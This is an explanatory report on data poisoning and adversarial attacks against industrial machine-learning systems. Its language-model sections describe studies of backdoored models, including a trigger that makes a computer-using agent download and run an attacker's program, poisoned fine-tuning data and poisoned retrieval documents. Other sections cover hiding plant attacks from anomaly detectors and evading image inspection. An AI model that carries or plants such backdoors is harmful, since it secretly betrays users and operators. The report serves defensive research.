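A site that wants to move the shared model by an amount d can send a change of 10d. If the model has nearly finished training, the other nine sites send changes close to zero, and the model moves by about d. The coordinator might notice that one change is much larger than the rest and cap its size. The attacker could then send a change of ordinary size in every round, and the outcome would depend on how strongly the honest sites pull the model back, as in the cooling water example. The coordinator can also replace the plain average with a rule that discounts outliers, but that rule may also discount an honest site with unusual machinery.

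### Text that a language model learns from or looks up

A firm can adapt a language model to its plant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These might come from maintenance reports, alarm logs and support tickets, so technicians, contractors and even customers could write part of the training data. The closest experiment to this case is *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), which demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts. Process alarms are similar, but they differ enough from alerts on an office network that the result may not carry over. People can read this kind of data, and a reviewer might notice a strange phrase in a maintenance report, but nobody is going to read 40,000 reports.

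Instead of training the model, a firm can connect it to a document store. When an engineer asks a question, a search program finds the documents most similar to the question and adds them to the model's input. The attacker needs only permission to add or edit a document, which most of the staff and some suppliers may have on a shared drive.

Strictly speaking, this isn't data poisoning, because the model learns nothing from the documents. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) likewise distinguishes poisoning, which acts through what a model has learned, from hostile text in its input, which acts while the model is in use. Once the firm finds the bad document, it can therefore delete it with no need to retrain the model. If the system lists the documents behind each answer, an engineer who doubts an answer can start by checking those.

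Very few documents are enough, because they only have to rank highly in a search. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each target question. A million harmless manuals on other subjects would give no protection, since the search would not return them. For code, *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) tests a store of 12,053 harmless entries and 85 samples with planted weaknesses, which make up about 0.7% of the total.

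### How many documents does it take to poison a language model?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Earlier experiments measured poison as a share of this text, and one planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of it. If an attacker always needed a fixed share, large models would be fairly safe, because the amount of poison would have to grow with the training data.

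Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient use of computing power. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the training data and ran every combination three times.

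Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

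The table compares those 250 documents with the number needed to fill 0.1% of the training data, at an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
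| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model. Under the old assumption that larger datasets dilute poison, the largest would have needed about 22 times as many as the smallest. A developer who doubles the training data therefore gains no protection from this attack, and also doubles the number of web pages where someone could have planted poisoned documents. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, the International AI Safety Report cites the result as evidence against the dilution assumption.

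In the cooling water example, the attacker's share of the readings was decisive because every genuine reading pulled the centre back towards 50 °C. Clean data probably counteracts a backdoor much less. The backdoor's trigger is a string that doesn't occur in clean text, so the model learns nothing from clean documents about what follows it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset some dilution of the poison.

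They repeated the test with a different behaviour, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They started from a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

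### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The formulas fitted to the Llama and German results imply that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about three to five, although the researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

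The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how the victim trains. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 16-fold increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, cut the number from 90 to 20. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of attacks through the web.

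Later experiments also show that a small number of poisoned samples can be enough, but the number needed varies. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses the length of the input as the trigger, reports an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned samples. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the training set, and the backdoor became common only from about 1,000.

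*SilentCall* also finds that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the training data. However, its amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a much weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Clean examples help the attacker in one respect, because they teach the model to behave normally without the trigger. A model trained on too few of them misbehaves all the time and is easy to catch.

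So a fixed count found for one attack doesn't apply to every attack. A firm can't treat 250 documents as a safe limit, nor should it assume that 250 are enough to make a model do whatever an attacker wants.

### Does later training remove the backdoor?

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive the later stages of training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they don't draw a general rule from this because they compared only three mixtures.

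They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a firm that doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples to contradict it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour across a complete training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to be an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever the user's request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name.

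The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, and the smaller ones did so for 51.9% and 13.1%. None of them issued it on a separate set of ordinary requests, and their normal performance didn't suffer. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule as a fact. Imitation conversations that showed an agent obeying the rule reached only 3.2% with the largest model, and they are easier to filter out.

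But 0.1% of that training data is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent's success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. That figure comes from a single training run. The 2,500 short documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones. A similar quantity of poison therefore reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' work but rarely produced a harmful command in Hu and colleagues'. Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

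The comparison supports an objection in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Souly and colleagues planted a harmless test behaviour in models far smaller than today's largest, which doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach one of the largest models to steal data. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Still, 1.4% might be enough for an attacker whose poisoned model reaches a million users.

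### Getting the documents into the training data

The attacker also has to get the 250 documents past the people who prepare the data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely an attacker is to succeed by posting comments on other people's websites. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, and inserted the comments into saved copies instead of live sites.

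Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The program that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. At that rate, 250 successes would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

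But an attacker can see which pages have comments and skip the rest. The chance of success per comment then rises to about 4%, so 250 successes would take about 6,300 comments, if the sites accept them.

The attack is also harder than this suggests because the inserted comments are short. They averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain far less poison. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the false claims that read like ordinary opinions.

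They also trained models on that more natural kind of poison, which favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their agent. The results may differ because clean text contains many opinions about Boeing and Airbus but nothing that contradicts an arbitrary rule about a file path.

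### What carries over to a small sensor model

Dilution does work against availability attacks. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. They used larger shares of poison than the backdoor experiments do. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

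Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Since ε is a share, clean data reduces the damage. If a were 1, halving the share would halve it. Halder and colleagues prove that a would normally be 2 for a smooth, well-behaved learning problem. The values they measured weren't whole numbers, and they tentatively attribute this to data in which rare examples carry much of the information.

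The share of poisoned data also decides the outcome for the cooling water detector, so Souly and colleagues' count of 250 does not apply. Adding clean data does help the detector's owner, unless the attacker controls the only thermometer.

For the soother inspection network, it is less clear whether the number of poisoned photographs or their share matters more. The number may matter more, because clean photographs contain no blue dots, just as clean text contains no trigger string. Zhang and colleagues' robot-arm trial doesn't settle this, because its five altered demonstrations were also a tenth of the training set. In a factory with 5,000 photographs the distinction hardly matters, since 1% is only 50 photographs, which a labelling contractor could supply in an afternoon.

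A firm that trains a small detector entirely on its own readings can ignore expired domains and poisoned web comments, but should worry about who can write to the historian. A firm that fine-tunes a language model has to ask whether anyone could add a few dozen examples, even if outsiders supplied less than 1% of the data.

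## Can false sensor data make a plant's detector miss an attack?

If an attacker falsifies a level sensor to make a tank overflow, the plant's anomaly detector should raise an alarm. In studies from 2020 to 2022, Kravchik and colleagues tested whether an attacker could first use false readings to make the detector treat the attack as normal. They initially concluded that such detectors were hard to poison, but later hid most of the attacks they tried, using an attacker who knew a great deal about the detector and the plant.

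### How the detector works

The detector in these studies is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the network learns regularities, such as a tank's level rising when water flows in. After training, it reconstructs normal readings accurately, but if the reported level falls while the flow meter shows water coming in, the reconstruction will differ noticeably from the readings.

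At each moment, the detector takes the largest error among all the signals it monitors. A brief spike may be harmless, so the detector raises an alarm only if this error stays above a threshold τ for K readings in a row:

alarm if min(e₁, e₂, …, e_K) > τ

Here e₁ to e_K are the largest errors at the last K readings. With K = 3 and a threshold of 0.2, errors of 0.31, 0.25 and 0.22 set off the alarm, but errors of 0.31, 0.25 and 0.18 don't. In the 2021 and 2022 studies, every signal normally ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so an error of 0.2 was a fifth of a sensor's normal range.

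The network reconstructs a window of consecutive readings at once. A window of 2 readings contains little more than the plant's current state, while a window of 30 also shows how the level and the flow change together over time.

Because of concept drift, engineers have to retrain such a detector on recent readings, which may include false ones.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker controls one sensor. The controller and the detector both receive the same false values from it, because the attacker can't get into the protected network that connects the controller to the rest of the plant's computers. Some earlier studies assumed the attacker could send one value to the controller and another to the detector, which gives the attacker far more freedom.

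But Kravchik and colleagues assume this attacker knows everything about the detector, including when the plant will retrain it. Without knowing the timing, the attacker would have to repeat the false readings until the plant retrained the detector on them.

The plant retrains the detector only on readings that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to approach the harmful reading in small steps, as in the cooling water example. The attacker also has to keep the retrained detector from raising repeated false alarms during normal operation, because they would make the operators suspicious.

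Each poisoning step is a whole sequence of false readings. Many plant signals repeat in cycles, as when a tank fills and empties, so a poisoned sequence has to cover at least one full cycle to pass as normal.

### Results on water systems

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used recordings from the SWaT test plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings cover 51 signals over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks.

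Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks that falsified a sensor and tried to hide them by poisoning the detector. They limited the size of the attacks because tests on artificial signals had shown that they couldn't hide large ones. They could still hide only four of the ten. One of the four needed no poisoning because, at its limited size, it never reached the alarm threshold of 0.2. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1, they could no longer hide it. For the other three, the poisoning failed when they added two related signals to the detector.

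They concluded that these detectors are harder to poison than image classifiers. Physical laws tie a plant's signals together, so a false level reading has to be consistent with the flow and the state of the pumps. They also suggested that such a small network has little spare capacity, so an attacker can hardly change its weights without making it worse at reconstructing normal readings.

In 2021, with Battista Biggio as a co-author, they got a very different result. They chose seven SWaT attacks, all on tank levels, and hid them all from a detector with a window of 2. They calculated the false readings in two ways, and the table shows how many poisoned sequences the simpler method needed. "Failed" means it found no solution in 300 attempts.

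| SWaT attack | False level reading | Window of 2 | Window of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises slowly | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | Jumps to very high | 1 | 15 |
| 16 | Falls slowly | 3 | Failed |
| 31 | Jumps to low | 11 | 39 |
| 32 | Jumps to very high | 1 | 5 |
| 33 | Jumps to high | 2 | 19 |
| 36 | Jumps to very low | 1 | 32 |

The threshold was 0.1 for attacks 3, 16 and 31, and 0.2 for the rest. At 0.2, the two slow attacks took only one or two sequences regardless of the window, because a gradual change produces small errors to begin with.

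Adding signals to the detector was an unreliable defence. For attacks 33 and 36, the poisoning worked against the 2021 detector even though it monitored exactly the four signals that had blocked the poisoning a year earlier.

The attacks themselves may have become easier to hide. Most attacks in the 2020 study pushed a reading beyond anything in the training data, and in both studies such attacks were harder to hide than ones within the normal range. The SWaT recordings don't include the true levels during an attack, so for the 2021 study the researchers recreated the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation. The false readings in the recreated attacks differed from the true ones by no more than the width of the normal range. But the researchers also changed how they trained the detector, so comparing the two studies can't show which change mattered.

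Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, added two more water systems. BATADAL is a simulated distribution network with nine controllers. WADI is a real but scaled-down network where large tanks supply smaller consumer tanks. They tried to hide two attacks on BATADAL that make a tank overflow and one on WADI that increases the chemical dose. With windows of up to 20, the simpler method hid all three attacks using one to three sequences. With a window of 30, it needed eight sequences on BATADAL and failed on WADI, where the more elaborate method succeeded with 32.

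Even a few poisoned sequences can amount to a lot of data. In the tests on artificial signals, ten poisoned sequences were as long as the entire training set, and many attacks needed several times that. Kravchik and colleagues therefore credit the detectors with "a certain inherent robustness". An operator may notice false readings that continue for that long, and ordinary drift may undo the poisoning in the meantime.

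### A plant that reacts

Recorded data don't change in response to an attack, but in a running plant the controller acts on the false reading, which changes the flows, pressures and levels reported by the sensors the attacker hasn't tampered with. The attacker has to predict those changes too, because the detector monitors several signals together.

Kravchik and colleagues tested this safely on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard benchmark in control engineering. The plant makes two liquid products from four gases and has 41 measurements and 12 variables controllers can adjust. It shuts down if certain pressures, temperatures or liquid levels leave their safe range.

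The attacker wanted to cause a shutdown that would be hard to trace because it would happen after the false readings had ended and in a different part of the plant from the sensor. In one attack, the false readings overstate the flow of liquid from a vessel called the separator into the next one, the stripper. The controller partly closes the valve between them, and liquid builds up in the separator. When the true readings return, they show that the flow is far too low, so the controller opens the valve. Liquid surges into the stripper and takes it past its safety limit.

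Kravchik and colleagues devised four such attacks and hid all of them from a detector with a window of 20.

| Attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts with poisoning | Poisoned sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feed reading too high | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2. Separator outflow too high | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3. Separator outflow too low | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4. Separator outflow stuck | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to warn anyone. The table gives one outcome for each attack and no success rate, so it shows that an attacker could hide the attacks but not how often this would work.

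The attack took a lot of preparation. The researchers had to train two models on simulated attacks, one to predict how the other signals would respond to a false reading and one to predict whether the plant would shut down. A real attacker would need a similarly faithful simulator, since practising on the plant itself would probably attract attention. The researchers also had to abandon their more elaborate method because its results on this plant were too erratic.

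Timing was another difficulty, because the same attack could shut the plant down or leave it running, depending on the state of the process when it began. Poisoning could also bring on a shutdown too early. Kravchik and colleagues tried attack 3 at several strengths and 15 starting times, with and without four poisoned sequences beforehand. After poisoning, the plant shut down more often at every strength, and shutdowns began at lower strengths.

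An early shutdown would ruin the attacker's plan but still cost the plant money. An attacker who only wants to stop production doesn't need to poison anything. A large false reading trips the safety system at once, though its source will be obvious.

An attacker who edits old records in the historian avoids most of these problems. Kravchik and colleagues exclude this attacker from their threat model. The attacker would have to get into the part of the network they assume is protected, and would still have to falsify a live reading when the real attack begins.

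### If the attacker knows less

All the results so far assume the attacker has a copy of the detector. Kravchik and colleagues relaxed this assumption in three sets of tests on artificial signals.

They first changed the optimiser, the procedure that updates the network's weights during training. They report that poison calculated for one optimiser also worked with two others in 40% and 28% of cases (13 and nine successes out of 32). But their detailed results show only 16 cases in which the poison worked with the original optimiser, and they seem to have counted each one twice, once for each alternative. Out of 16, the rates are 81% and 56%, so guessing the wrong optimiser hindered the attack less than they suggest.

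In the next tests, the attacker guessed the detector's window length wrong. Poison made for a shorter window than the detector's usually worked, but poison made for a longer one usually failed. These tests put all the poison into the training data at once, without checking whether it would have raised an alarm on the way in, so the results overstate the attacker's success.

In the last tests, the attacker prepared poison for an autoencoder, but the plant used a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signal. The poison failed in all 70 combinations of settings, though fewer than 70 were fair tests because some of the attacks had also failed on the attacker's own autoencoder. More worryingly, the poison did reduce the convolutional network's error, by about as much as it reduced the autoencoder's, but not enough to hide the attack.

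A different architecture therefore gives a plant some protection, and keeping the design secret is sensible. But a plant that bought its detector from a vendor may share the design with many other customers, and an attacker could buy a copy.

Computing time is a weaker obstacle. Each attempt at improving the poison took between 28 and 84 seconds on a rented cloud computer, so the maximum of 300 attempts would take at most about seven hours. Kravchik and colleagues consider this too slow for calculating poison while the plant is running, but an attacker who plans ahead can calculate it beforehand.

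### Three defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to lower the alarm threshold, which forces the attacker to reduce the error further and take smaller steps. On SWaT, Kravchik and colleagues could lower it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. For attack 7, each window they tested had a threshold below which they couldn't hide the attack.

A plant with noisier sensors would start getting false alarms sooner. A low threshold could also interfere with retraining. The plant discards readings that raised an alarm, so a threshold that is too low would exclude genuine readings that had drifted, and the detector would become increasingly out of date.

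Longer windows reduce accuracy only slightly. Kravchik and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. Across all the SWaT attacks, the average F1 score was 0.846 with a window of 1, 0.828 with 30 and 0.824 with 40.

However, a longer window doesn't always help. When the researchers poisoned recorded signals from the Tennessee Eastman process, detectors with windows of 12 and 22 were no harder to poison than one with a window of 2, and a single poisoned sequence was nearly always enough to hide an attack. With a window of 42, the simpler poisoning method couldn't hide any version of one attack, but the more elaborate method hid them all with 45 to 114 sequences. A plant would have to test different windows on its own data.

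The third defence is to run two detectors with different window sizes and act on an alarm from either. The attacker then needs poisoned data that works on both. Kravchik and colleagues tried this with window sizes of 2 and 22.

| Detector | Sequences for an attack of size 0.4 | Sequences for an attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Window of 22 | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

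The 62 sequences are about six times as long as the training set. This result is the most promising of the three but the least tested, because it comes only from artificial signals and the simpler method. Running two detectors takes about twice the computing power of running one and produces more false alarms. If each raised a false alarm on one day in a hundred, independently of the other, operators would get one on nearly two days in a hundred.

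*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) supports the idea of adding a second detector. It pairs a conventional detector with one based on TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, and the second reliably caught attacks calculated to get past the first. Those attacks changed readings while the detectors were in use and didn't poison training data, so the result doesn't show that the pair would still work after retraining on poisoned data. But false readings couldn't poison a second detector that never retrained on the plant's data.

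Kravchik and colleagues' network also has a safeguard that needs no tuning. Its last layer can only output values between −1 and 1, while normal readings lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The network therefore can't learn to reproduce a reading far outside the normal range, however long the poisoning continues. This limit doesn't help against a false reading within the normal range, such as a low level reported for a full tank.

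### Are other detectors safer?

Kravchik and colleagues mostly attacked autoencoders. In Ozbek and colleagues' tests on SWaT, contamination often did the most damage to the detectors that performed best on clean data. These tests were easier for the attacker in one respect, because nothing screened the archive for alarms before training.

An autoencoder that reconstructs sequences had the best F1 score on clean data, 0.881. Adding attack readings equal to 1% of the training data cut the score to about 0.440. A detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.848 to 0.335, because an attack reading in that data becomes a close neighbour of any similar attack.

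Principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises all the signals in a few weighted sums, started lower, at 0.813, but lost at most 0.045. A rough calculation shows when that trade is worth making. Let p be the chance that attack readings have got into the archive, and suppose that each detector then does as badly as in its worst test. The expected F1 scores are

sequence autoencoder: 0.881 − 0.442p

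PCA: 0.813 − 0.045p

They are equal when p is about 0.17, so on these figures a firm should choose PCA if it thinks the chance of contamination is greater than about one in six. The comparison is approximate because Ozbek and colleagues scored the autoencoder on windows of 30 readings and PCA on single readings.

The tests also don't prove that PCA would resist a skilled poisoner, because Ozbek and colleagues added ordinary attack readings and didn't optimise them against any detector. They cite a 2009 study by Rubinstein and colleagues that successfully poisoned PCA-based detectors. Stability under poisoning also isn't enough by itself. In Ozbek's tests, a method called isolation forest never performed worse after poisoning, but it missed 42% of attack readings even when its training data were clean.

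### Forecasts and fault finders

Industrial firms also use sensor readings to forecast demand and diagnose faults, and researchers have recently begun to plant backdoors in models that do this kind of work.

*BACKTIME* (2024) was the first backdoor attack on forecasting models, according to *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence. When a short trigger pattern appears in the recent readings, the poisoned model forecasts a pattern the attacker has chosen. In the basic version, the trigger lasts four time steps and the false forecast lasts seven. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still forecast competitively. *BadTime* (2025) extends the idea to long-term forecasts.

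A power company with such a backdoor in its demand forecast might schedule too little generation for the evening peak. But to trigger the backdoor, the attacker would have to produce the right pattern in the live readings, which again means controlling a sensor or its data.

Earlier backdoors targeted models that classify a whole time series, as a predictive-maintenance model does when it decides from a vibration recording whether a bearing is worn. But *TimeGuard* describes that work as concerned with physiological and activity signals, and a method that works on those may not work on signals from machinery.

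Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) describe the most directly industrial of these experiments in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They trained a model to recognise voltage faults in a simulated power grid, the standard IEEE 123-bus test system, and planted a backdoor that made it report a faulty grid as normal when the trigger was present. They report success with 10% of the training data poisoned, and the attack became more effective as they increased that share. Accuracy on clean data fell from 87% to 84%.

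This is weak evidence about real grids. The data are simulated, and 10% is a large share. The attacker also takes part in training the model and later has to run the live readings through a program that adds the trigger. Someone with that much access could probably find an easier way to silence an alarm.

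## Can an attacker fool a deployed model without touching its training data?

Yes, and small changes to the input are often enough. Suppose a plant's attack detector receives 100 sensor readings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each reading by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, sums the results, adds a constant, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. During an attack, the total reaches 0.4 and the alarm sounds.

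The attacker lowers every reading with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every reading with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change reduces the total by 0.005, so 100 changes reduce it by 0.5. The total falls to −0.1 and the alarm stops, although no reading has moved by more than a twentieth of its range.

Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.05, an eighth of what the attacker needs. A detector can therefore work for years with noisy sensors and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of every error.

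*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. If a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and the attacker moves each input by ε in the worst direction, the weighted total shifts by εmn. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, each input would need to move only slightly more than 0.0004. A photograph has even more inputs, so the changes can be too small to see.

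In a plant, the attacker seldom controls every input. Someone who controls ten of the 100 sensors would have to change each reading by more than 0.4, and someone who controls three couldn't silence the alarm at all. Research on plants therefore usually limits how many sensors the attacker can falsify, while research on images usually limits how much each pixel can change.

### From a weighted sum to a deep network

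A deep network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one when its input changes very slightly. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how each pixel affects the loss. The method uses only the gradient's sign, and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε.

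Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits and normally gets about 1% of them wrong. With ε at a quarter of the scale from black to white, the network got 89.4% wrong. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. An ε of 0.007 changed a larger network's answer for one ordinary photograph.

A single step can miss, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

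xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π brings it back to that limit. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 120 can rise to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, but no higher. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that an earlier method with small steps and a cap gave better results than the single-step method.

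An anomaly detector gives each picture an anomaly score instead of choosing between labels. To get a cracked soother cherry past it, the attacker takes steps that lower the score.

### Attacks without access to the model's internals

Both formulas need the gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have, but the attacker can query the model instead. In the example above, they could nudge each reading in turn, see whether the total rises or falls, and learn the sign of all 100 weights in about 100 queries. This would take far too long for a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

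*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes a more efficient search from malware research, which repeatedly altered a malicious file, guided by the score an online classifier gave each version. A later attack needed only the classifier's yes-or-no output. But a failed attempt against a plant's detector would set off an alarm, so Erba and colleagues assume that an attacker can't experiment on it.

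An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, calculate adversarial examples for it, and use them on the deployed model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar things. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same adversarial example can fool networks with different designs and different training data.

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes a transfer attack on detectors for a small power system. The substitute was a neural network, and the targets were a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees. The paper reports that the detectors' F1 scores fell by 16 and 20 percentage points.

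The study suggests that an attack can transfer to a different kind of model, but not that an attacker could rely on it. The random forest's score fell from 0.67 to 0.57 only at the most damaging setting, and at most settings it rose. The 0.67 baseline is also doubtful, because the random forest had scored 0.93 in an earlier test on unaltered data.

### Attacks on inspection pictures

Newer inspection models are no more robust than the soother network that Rožanec and colleagues attacked. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of anomaly detectors against PGD with 1,000 steps. The attacker knew each model's internals and could change each pixel by up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale.

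The table shows some of their results on MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of products such as bottles. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a photograph of a defective product gets a higher anomaly score than one of a good product. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Detector | AUROC on clean pictures | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1% | 3.9% |
| SimpleNet | 99.6% | 2.3% |
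| GLASS | 99.9% | 6.7% |
| GeneralAD | 99.2% | 13.7% |
| PatchGuard | 88.1% | 71.1% |

PatchGuard, Nafez and colleagues' own method, was trained partly on attacked pictures. The other four methods did far worse than guessing because the attack raised the scores of good pictures and lowered those of defective ones. Someone trying to get bad parts through inspection would alter only the pictures of those parts, so these figures probably overstate the effect of such an attack.

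Some detectors don't provide a usable gradient. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies one that needs as few as four pictures of good parts. It cuts a new picture into patches and measures how far each is from the most similar patch in the good pictures. Changing a pixel can abruptly change which good patch is most similar, which makes the gradient too erratic to follow.

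Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distances and attacked that instead. After 20 steps of PGD, with the same limit of 8 on each pixel, the real detector gave defective pictures lower scores than good ones. The substitute may not be necessary, since Nafez and colleagues had already defeated PatchCore, which also compares patches with their nearest neighbours. A detector can therefore be vulnerable even if its gradient is hard to use.

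The clean scores in the table are optimistic. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) warns that near-perfect results on MVTec AD may not reflect real production lines. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in its images with random textures, and popular detectors lost 1.7 to 16 percentage points with no attacker involved. If a factory's model fails when the conveyor belt changes, the factory should fix that before defending against PGD.

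### Attacks through the camera

In the PGD experiments, the attacker changes the image file. An attacker who can't reach the file has to change the object or its surroundings, without knowing exactly how they will appear on camera. A pattern calculated for one photograph may stop working when the angle or lighting changes. The usual solution is to choose a pattern that works well on average over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions.

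An adversarial pattern can be easy to see. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) describes a patch by Brown and colleagues that can be used in many different scenes. It also describes Robust Physical Perturbations, a method by Eykholt and colleagues for making patterns that keep working when conditions change. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that this method uses black and white blocks, and describes another patch designed to fool automatic shop checkouts.

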